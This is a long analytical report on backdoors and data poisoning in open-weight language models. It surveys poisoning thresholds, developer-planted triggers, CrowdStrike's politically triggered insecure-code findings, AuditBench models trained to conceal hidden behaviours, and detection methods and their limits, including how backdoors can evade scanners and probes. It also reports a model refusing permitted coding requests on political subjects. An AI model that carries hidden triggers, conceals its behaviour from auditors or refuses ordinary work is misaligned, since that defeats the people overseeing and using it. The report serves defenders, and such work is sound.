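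A developer can filter out planted text, but missing even a small share of it may let through a backdoor that needs only 250 documents. If a filter catches 99% of planted documents, an attacker who publishes 25,000 can still expect 250 to get through. Filters should work well against nonsense, such as the texts in *Winter Soldier*, but poorly against the technical notes that worked best in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

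Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, because the people who write them usually don't control the site. A developer could remove all comments, but this would also lose useful discussions. It could also compare copies of a page from different dates and inspect anything a visitor had added. Websites can help by requiring an account and limiting how fast people post. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could prevent many attacks through comments.

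Another defence is to have a language model rewrite the training text, which some developers already do to improve its quality. When Graf and colleagues paraphrased pages containing planted comments, gibberish after a trigger survived in only 1.2% of them, and a trigger attached to a harmful answer survived in 6.7%. But the claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A document that states a false rule in plain English might survive just as often, though neither team tested this.

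Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, improved the rewriting method for fine-tuning data by showing the rewriting model similar but harmless examples each time. Across five attacks on four models, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. The rate was 40.2% with rewriting but no examples, and 49.0% with the best other defence. In a timing test, rewriting, training and testing together took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7.

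That is a real improvement with a modest downside, but a backdoor that works 30.7% of the time is still dangerous. Rewriting trillions of tokens of pretraining text would cost far more than rewriting a small fine-tuning set. The developer also has to trust the model that does the rewriting, which in this study was a modified open-weight model from a third party.

Developers can also be more selective about their sources. TildeOpen's developers, who wanted their model to represent different languages more fairly, removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and believed they were the first to filter Russian state propaganda in this way. A blocklist can't include a site that nobody has identified yet, so an attacker could run an honest-looking website for years before adding the planted text. Restricting the data to trusted publishers would be safer, but it would leave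 much less text, especially in smaller languages, where an attacker can also most easily supply a large share of the available text.

Publishing the training data helps both attackers and defenders. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can see which sources an open-data developer uses and test planted text on the same filters. But if somebody later finds a suspicious trigger, anyone can search the published data for it, though the search may find nothing if the attacker used a method like the one in *Winter Soldier*. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, so only they can search it.

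The insurer can't clean data that a developer has already used, but it can control the data it uses for its own fine-tuning. Its claims archive contains letters from thousands of strangers. A claimant would struggle to plant a backdoor alone, because a letter normally supplies only the question in a training example and the insurer's staff write the answer. A contractor hired to write the answers could do it with a small number of examples, however large the archive is. If the insurer records who wrote each answer, it can at least remove the contractor's answers and retrain the model from the original weights.

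## Could the developer of an open-weight model be the adversary?

An outsider who plants text on the web has to get it past a developer's filters, then hope that later training doesn't erase the backdoor. A dishonest developer can avoid both problems by adding the backdoor at the end of training. It can also test the backdoor in private until it works, then sign the result. Pinning a version and checking its signature don't help the adopter, because the malicious version is the official one. The developer also doesn't have to disguise the backdoor from reviewers, as Jia Tan did with the XZ Utils code, because reviewers can't read a model's weights the way they read code.

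A single employee might plant a backdoor without the company knowing. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, about 90 poisoned conversations were enough to create one, so an employee who prepares training examples might not need help. But an employee has less control than the company. Clean preference training almost removed the backdoor in that experiment, and the company's records might show who added the examples.

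A government can place a recruit on the developer's staff, or order the company to cooperate and keep quiet. It may also be willing to wait years before using a trigger, which a company with shareholders would find hard to justify. Any government could try this with a developer on its territory. Public debate is mostly about China, because most of the best open-weight models come from there.

### The case for concern

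In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare these models with equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

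Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a House examination of three companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own-brand model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

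Anysphere's case is probably the most instructive for an adopter, because a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could have bought one unknowingly. The insurer could make the same mistake if it bought its assistant from a supplier. The supplier's fine-tuning might not have removed any backdoor in the original model.

The chairs also worry about dependence on Chinese models, which made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading model hub. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argues that such dependence gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026).

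DoorDash's evidence suggests that switching models is often easier than moving away from Huawei was. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) also points out that a downloaded model can stay in use even if its developer changes the terms for newer versions. Beijing could withhold future models, but it couldn't disable the copy the insurer already has.

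China's legal power over its developers is a stronger reason for concern. Its rules for generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. These rules call for censorship and disclosure rather than sabotage, but they give the state a say in how companies train their models, and the state could try to extend that influence in secret.

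In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of copying American models. The agencies allege that the developers collected billions of tokens of output from models such as Claude and GPT, in breach of the providers' terms, and think the Chinese government probably knew. If the agencies are right, that is a reason to be cautious about what these companies say, but sabotaging customers would be very different from copying a competitor's model.

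The House investigators also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models. This shows that the army wants to use the models, but not that it can control the copies Americans download. An army that relies on a model also has some interest in keeping it sound.

The report's 12 recommendations include a programme to build American open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, a provenance standard, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Cursor's customers could have learned about Moonshot from such a list. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. In Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery predicts that companies will otherwise ignore security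 to get a lower initial cost.

### What government tests have found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models and publishes the results. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The comparison included tests of *agent hijacking*, CAISI's term for prompt injection against an agent. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

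CAISI also tried a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With it, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These results are more than a year old, and a newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested weights downloaded from Hugging Face and run on the testers' own servers. The testers tried to hijack the model through e-mails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks in each situation, but none succeeded. Against attacks that software tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 lasted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. Chinese models therefore vary a good deal in how easily they can be hijacked, and the DeepSeek figures are a poor guide to the rest.

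Other safeguards were weaker. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent to build attacks on known software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't prevent this kind of work either. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with nobody defending it.

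An attacker can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The House report cites a test in which removing them cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. It also cites public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean banks with a tool running on a DeepSeek model. Avoiding Chinese models would not have protected the banks, because the attacker chose the model.

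CAISI also measured political bias. In one dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with 7% of the party's talking points in English and about 26% in Chinese. The second test used a larger set of questions, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

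CAISI isn't a neutral party. It announced the DeepSeek results with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". But it also publishes results that favour Chinese developers, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests (CAISI, 2026).

### Did political words make DeepSeek write insecure code?

The American security company CrowdStrike looked for something closer to a trigger. For 50 programming tasks, its researchers added a phrase such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet" to the instructions that set up the model. The phrase was irrelevant to the task, so it should not have affected the code.

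The researchers tried 121 versions of the instructions, including one with no added phrase, and sent every task to each model five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights directly because DeepSeek's own app might have added filters. Another language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. Compared with a person's scores for 85 of the answers, that model was 91% accurate at spotting insecure code.

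CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) or Falun Gong (a religious movement that China bans).

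The model refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong. It often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then replied that it couldn't help. There was no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

In a follow-up test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site looked finished but let anyone open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

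The 27.2% figure deserves some caution. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, of which 68 were insecure with this phrase and about 48 without any phrase. The increase also appears to be the largest among 120 phrases, and the largest of many results is usually partly due to chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, because it gave a figure for only this scenario.

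Even if the effect is real, it may not be deliberate. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow subject unexpectedly changes its behaviour on others. Training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and those words may then have made its responses worse in general, including its code.

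Irrelevant wording might also make any model's code worse. *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026) reviews studies that consistently found that superficial changes in wording affect a model's performance, including on security tasks. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models introduce more security flaws as requests become less clear, complete and consistent. These effects could explain why an added phrase changes the code, but not why politically sensitive phrases would change it more than others.

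DeepSeek's models can also write insecure code when the prompt contains no political phrase. In *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote secure code in 37 of 75 ordinary scenarios (49.3%), the lowest score of four models. The best, an American model, scored 93.3%, but it failed every time once the researchers added demands that could be met only by making the code less secure. An adopter should review code from any of these models.

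A saboteur would have had little use for some of what CrowdStrike saw. A refusal attracts attention and gives the victim no insecure code to install. One of the flawed programs wasn't valid code, so it wouldn't have run. The triggers that researchers plant often work nearly every time, whereas this one raised the rate of insecure code from 19% to 27%. On the other hand, a state that wanted to deny sabotage might prefer a small effect, and the phrases name people and places that the Chinese government treats as threats. CrowdStrike's explanation is more likely, but its test can't rule out sabotage.

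### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor?

CrowdStrike's study, CAISI's published results and the House report's five main findings do not identify any backdoor that a developer planted in a major open-weight release. The House report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

This is only mildly reassuring. CAISI measured how capable the models were, how well they resisted misuse and how closely they followed the party line. Those tests would reveal a hidden trigger only by accident. Ordinary use would probably have exposed a crude backdoor by now, but not one with a rare trigger.

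### Why a developer might not risk it

A developer that was caught could lose nearly everything. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. Much of that value depends on people continuing to trust and use its models. The developer also can't take back the evidence, because thousands of people have copies of the weights and can test them with better methods years later.

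This is a good reason to doubt that a developer would act on its own initiative. It's weaker for an employee, who doesn't bear most of the loss, or a government willing to accept the damage in a crisis. A developer could also blame poisoned data or a training mistake, and might well be believed.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes China's open-weight developers as a wide range of organisations with different commercial strategies. This variety makes a single coordinated plan less likely, though the same government has power over all of them.

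Anyone can study open weights. CrowdStrike, for example, ran DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's filters and read its reasoning. With a closed model, outsiders can only send questions to the provider's servers, and the provider could change the model overnight or give one customer a different version. The developer of an open-weight model has to put the same backdoor in every copy, including those that researchers download, so researchers could find it, though they aren't necessarily likely to.

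A model that the insurer runs itself also can't send data to its maker on its own, because weights are numbers and can't open a network connection. According to IANS, the House committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. This protection is weaker if the insurer gives the model tools, as JFrog's password-stealing adapter showed.

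Closed models require trust too. The provider usually receives every question, and its owners and government have power over it. Uren points to Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose answers described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The example is silly, but it shows that an American developer's model can also be biased in its owner's favour. Switching to an American provider would free the insurer from the Chinese government's influence, but not from the risk of a dishonest employee or poisoned training data.

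### When Hugging Face needed a Chinese model

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion shows how an outright ban could hinder defenders. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

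Hugging Face, an American company, switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the attack, which OpenAI's American models had carried out. Running GLM-5.2 on its own servers also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an emergency happens. Its business depends on open models, so it has an interest in promoting them, but the problem it describes is practical.

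The experience shows that an adopter can get a lot of use from a model without trusting its developer completely, though it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is free of backdoors. A backdoor has far less opportunity to do harm in a model that reads logs on an isolated machine than in an agent that can send e-mail and approve payments.

Opinions differ on what governments should do about Chinese models. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, Chinese industry experts call the House inquiry politically driven and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The source is partisan, but the point about costs is reasonable. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, has said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". In an August commentary, CNAS (2026) rejects both a ban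 and inaction, and calls for more evidence about the risks and for measures to hold back China's developers.

### How to tell the problems apart

Biased answers, successful jailbreaks, insecure code and backdoors are different problems, and each would affect the insurer differently. People often cite one of the first three as a sign that a model contains a backdoor.

| Problem | Who can take advantage | What it looks like in tests |
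|---|---|---|
| Political bias | Whoever benefits from the slant | The slant follows the subject and often the language, however the tester words the question |
| Weak safeguards | Anyone who can get text to the model | Many unrelated attacks work |
| Insecure output | Anyone who finds the flaw | Flaws vary, and also appear in answers to neutral requests |
| Deliberate backdoor | Mainly whoever knows the trigger | One useful action or flaw appears under a narrow condition and almost never otherwise |

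Political bias would hardly affect an assistant that answers questions about claims. Weak safeguards would matter more, because the assistant reads letters from strangers, any of which could contain instructions. Insecure code would matter if the insurer's programmers used the model. All three problems can occur without anyone intending harm, so an adopter can measure them and decide whether they are acceptable for the job.

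Researchers could narrow down the cause of CrowdStrike's result in two ways. They could replace "Tibet" with regions that are politically sensitive in other countries. If the code got worse by the same amount, the Chinese government's concerns would probably not be the cause. They could also check whether the flaws were random or whether the same exploitable flaw kept appearing. A repeated, exploitable flaw would be much stronger evidence of sabotage than code that doesn't run.

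DeepSeek could run a better test, because it presumably has copies of the model from different stages of training. If the effect first appeared after the stage that taught the model political restrictions, that would support CrowdStrike's explanation. If it first appeared after training on examples that paired certain names with insecure code, someone would need to explain where those examples came from.

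Even a precise, useful trigger wouldn't show who had planted it. An outsider could have poisoned the data, or an employee could have acted alone. With XZ Utils, the disguised code and the history of Jia Tan's changes made the intent fairly clear. Weights don't contain a comparable history, so proof against a developer would probably have to come from its training records, internal messages or staff.

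## Can an adopter find a backdoor before using a model?

The insurer may never learn who planted a backdoor in its model, but it would be enough to detect the backdoor before the assistant handles a claim. Scanners for malicious files don't help because they look for code. The insurer has to test the model's behaviour or examine its weights instead.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A benchmark measures how many of a fixed set of questions a model answers correctly. If a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary inputs, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, a single strange answer would hardly change the score.

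*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept aside, and the model is as accurate as the supplier promised. But the supplier has built it so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, always gets the loan approved. The supplier can sell this secret to applicants. Random checks would miss the backdoor because almost no ordinary application contains the change.

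In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a model misbehave. This covers more ground than a benchmark, but the testers still have to guess what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent does this. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

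The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue. The hardest models were those that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were later penalised in training for confessing it. On those, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

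Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, so they are easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger. One behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, was closer to a backdoor. The agent rarely discovered it by chatting, but did so in 29 of 32 runs on the less resistant models with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. This worked because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

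### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

If the insurer has a trusted copy of the original model, comparing hashes is enough to check whether the model it received is identical. If the two should differ, for example because a supplier has fine-tuned the model for insurance work, it is more useful to subtract one set of weights from the other.

Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average. This easily exposed the backdoored Phi-2, which had behaved almost exactly like the original on eight ordinary prompts. The change in its most altered row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

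Fine-tuning makes the result much harder to interpret. Tanveer compared three altered versions of a small Llama model with the original. The largest change was 20.4 standard deviations above average in a version with directly edited weights, 14.6 in one fine-tuned to contain a backdoor, and 14.1 in one fine-tuned on harmless examples. The test correctly flagged all three as changed, but an insurer that had ordered fine-tuning would expect a flag even if the model had no backdoor.

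IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reached a similar conclusion through a larger effort, its TrojAI programme. The programme started in 2020 and paid teams to build backdoor detectors, which government evaluators tested on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, say that analysing weights is fast and works best on small models when a set of reference models is available. In large, complex models, a backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out.

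### Having a language model review the change

A list of altered weights doesn't show what the alteration does. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to describe the effect in words. A script calculated which words a fine-tuned model had become more likely to write and put the results on one page. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was for, and judged whether the fine-tuned model did anything else that could affect security.

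Bulut planted backdoors in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model that writes code. When the prompt contained a phrase such as "the Beech trial", the model wrote code that contacted a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On one page, a row showed that the fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", though the page couldn't show the trigger.

The defender needs the trusted original model, the fine-tuned weights and an accurate description of the intended change. The defender also needs enough computing power to make a few dozen harmless fine-tuned versions, which show what normal changes look like.

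Bulut also tested a simpler method, which runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same six ordinary tasks and lists the words that the fine-tuned one has become more likely to write. The same language model reviewed both kinds of page:

| Models flagged | Summary of the weight change | Comparison of the models' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fully fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
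| Clean, fully fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The false-alarm rate for the weight summary was 2.2%, and the true rate is probably below about 4.1%. The reviewer described the backdoor correctly in all 40 cases. When the change of address was presented as intended in the description, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47.

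Comparing outputs worked at least as well as the other method for full fine-tuning and far better for adapters. None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the comparison still worked because training had made the attacker's word slightly more likely even without it. An attacker could try to prevent this by penalising any change on ordinary inputs, as the BadEngram experiment did. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about either method.

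The weight summary was also much worse at finding other kinds of backdoor. The reviewer flagged 6 of 15 models that added a web request and none of 12 that changed one character in an address. A careful attacker might prefer the one-character change, since a programmer could easily overlook it too. In a small test on models with a billion weights, the reviewer found all nine backdoors and flagged none of 27 clean models. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model as large as the insurer's.

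### Reconstructing the trigger

An adopter without a trusted copy can search for the trigger. Reese and colleagues call this *trigger inversion* and consider it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models got larger. The search takes a lot of computing power. A model's vocabulary may contain 32,000 or more tokens, which allows over 10²² possible five-token triggers, so a scanner can't try them all.

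Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow the search. The team, from Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The model often recites poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
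2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, and a low total is suspicious:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood

*Attention* measures how much the model draws on the candidate text while processing the question. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. *Entropy*, −Σ *p* log *p* over the possible next tokens, is low when nearly all the probability is on one token. The last term is the average log probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the candidate makes the model answer differently.

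The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that wrote a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. These backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough. In one small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But step 4 needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. The team used text similarity to detect the fixed sentence and a program that finds security flaws to check the code. The insurer might need another test for a model that recommends payment in different words each time.

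BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of an answer to many ordinary prompts. Normally the continuation depends on the prompt. If one starting token nearly always leads to the same text, BAIT flags that text as a possible hidden response. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the method assumes a backdoored model will complete the attacker's text when given its first token, even without the trigger.

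In a test on 153 models, BAIT scored 0.98 on average, compared with about 0.61 for other methods, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). This means that if someone picked one backdoored and one clean model at random, BAIT would rate the backdoored one as more suspicious 98% of the time. It did less well on Microsoft's models:

| Backdoored model family | Found by BAIT | Found by Microsoft's scanner |
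|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |
| A small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Not finished after 24 hours | 83% |

Microsoft's team ran this comparison mostly on models it had made itself, so the results may favour its own scanner. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor*, where the trigger was the length of the input, though it didn't wrongly flag the clean models.

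Microsoft's approach has a similar weakness if the model doesn't recite its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. In Tanveer's separate test, a fine-tuned model produced the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 samples but never produced the trigger. A model with directly edited weights produced neither, perhaps because it had no poisoned examples to memorise.

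Neither test used Microsoft's complete scanner, but both give evidence of a limitation that Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers mainly studied triggers that are fixed phrases, and an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context or train the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger.

### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, used to distinguish one kind of text from another. Anthropic's researchers built probes that detected when their Sleeper Agents models were about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 0.99 on the scale used for BAIT. Some were built from general contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

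The probe detects misbehaviour only when something has activated the backdoor. Before adoption, the insurer would still have to supply the trigger, so the probe is more useful for monitoring a model in service. It may also fail on a different family of models, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade the probe.

The results look similar when researchers break the activations into simpler patterns. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some patterns separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the triggers, and a pattern that detected the trigger didn't always control the model's response to it.

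An adopter may be able to find the right subject without activating the backdoor. When the Harry Potter researchers ranked their 512 texts using the model's activations, the one relevant text came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would still have had to recognise it.

AuditBench better shows how much such tools help in practice. Tools that read or altered activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained more thoroughly to hide their behaviour. The agent sometimes followed false leads or failed to understand a useful result.

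An adopter of an open-weight model can use any of these methods, because it has the weights and can record the activations. It also needs suitable example prompts and someone who can interpret the results.

### The Weight-Space study's scanner

Tanveer combined several of these ideas in a scanner that can work without a trusted copy of the model. It gives the model rare and special tokens, looks for unusual answers or activations, then tries the most promising tokens in realistic conversations. If the model makes a dangerous request, such as asking to run a program, the scanner labels it backdoored. It labels a model suspicious if the evidence is weaker, and clean if it finds none.

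The scanner correctly identified four of the five backdoored models and recovered some of their hidden requests, such as one to open the Windows calculator. It labelled the fifth backdoored model and all 17 clean models as suspicious.

Based on these results, the insurer could use the scanner to reject a model but never to approve one. A "suspicious" rating meant very little because every clean model received it. The successful detections also call for some caution, because Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on the same 22 models, and some of the backdoored ones were different versions of the same model. The backdoored model that the scanner missed was related to GGUF and Ollama, which many adopters use.

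### What happens when a hub scans every model?

Adopters could avoid much of this work if the hub scanned models for them. Microsoft describes its research as a basis for finding backdoored models at scale. But even a small false-alarm rate is a serious problem when almost all models are clean.

Hugging Face had about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026. Suppose that five contain a backdoor and that a scanner finds all five, with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

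3,270,000 × 0.01 ≈ 32,700 clean models flagged

A flagged model would then have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of containing a backdoor. If each flagged model took a day to investigate, one analyst would need about 150 years to check them all. At the 2.2% rate that Bulut measured, the scanner would flag about 72,000 clean models.

The scanner would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 in a million to flag no more than five clean models. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about two million clean models without a false alarm. The largest group of ordinary clean models in the studies above had 320.

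The hub could start by scanning the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms, which a small team could investigate. This would leave out most of the little-known models that an attacker might upload, but few people download those.

Investigating an alarm may not settle whether somebody planted the trigger. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading patterns from their training data. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a weakness without having planted it, so the adopter may have good reason to reject the model even if its developer is honest.

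### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All of these methods rely on a backdoor leaving some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

Their theorem concerns classifiers, which choose between two answers, written as 1 and −1. The attacker trains a classifier *h̃* and keeps a secret key. Given almost any input *x*, the key lets the attacker make a slightly different input *x′* that gets the opposite answer:

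*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program can tell *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof covers two situations, which differ in what the tester can see.

If a tester can only query a model, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The altered classifier checks whether a hidden part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer only if it is. To find such an input without the attacker's key, the tester would have to forge a signature.

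**The tester can see all the weights and the training data.** Here the proof covers only certain simple networks:

- In networks that use *random Fourier features*, training adjusts only the last step, after a layer of random calculations. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. This rests on the difficulty of lattice problems, which some modern encryption also relies on.
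- For networks with one hidden layer of simple units called ReLUs, the proof assumes that it is hard to find certain sparse patterns in random-looking data.

In both cases, the attacker follows the normal training procedure with the normal data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers.

An adopter of an open-weight model can inspect its weights, so the result for any classifier doesn't guarantee that a backdoor would stay hidden. The stronger result doesn't cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, and a trained model's weights don't follow one. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of hiding how a program works that is still far too inefficient to use. In that proof, even the models without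 a backdoor have to contain obfuscated programs.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to some networks with many layers. Its result is stronger in one respect, because even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell an altered network from an unaltered one. The attacker knows a secret change that can be added to any input while leaving the network's output almost the same, so the network could produce nearly the same output for two very different images.

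The network's first layer must consist of fixed random weights, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models learn their first layer, so they don't meet these conditions. The backdoor also wouldn't make a model write a chosen command.

These theorems rule out an efficient scanner that works on every possible model. They don't show that anyone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a practical language model, and the scanners above found many of the backdoors that researchers planted. But an attacker only needs a backdoor that gets past the scanners adopters use.

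### Removing a backdoor without finding it

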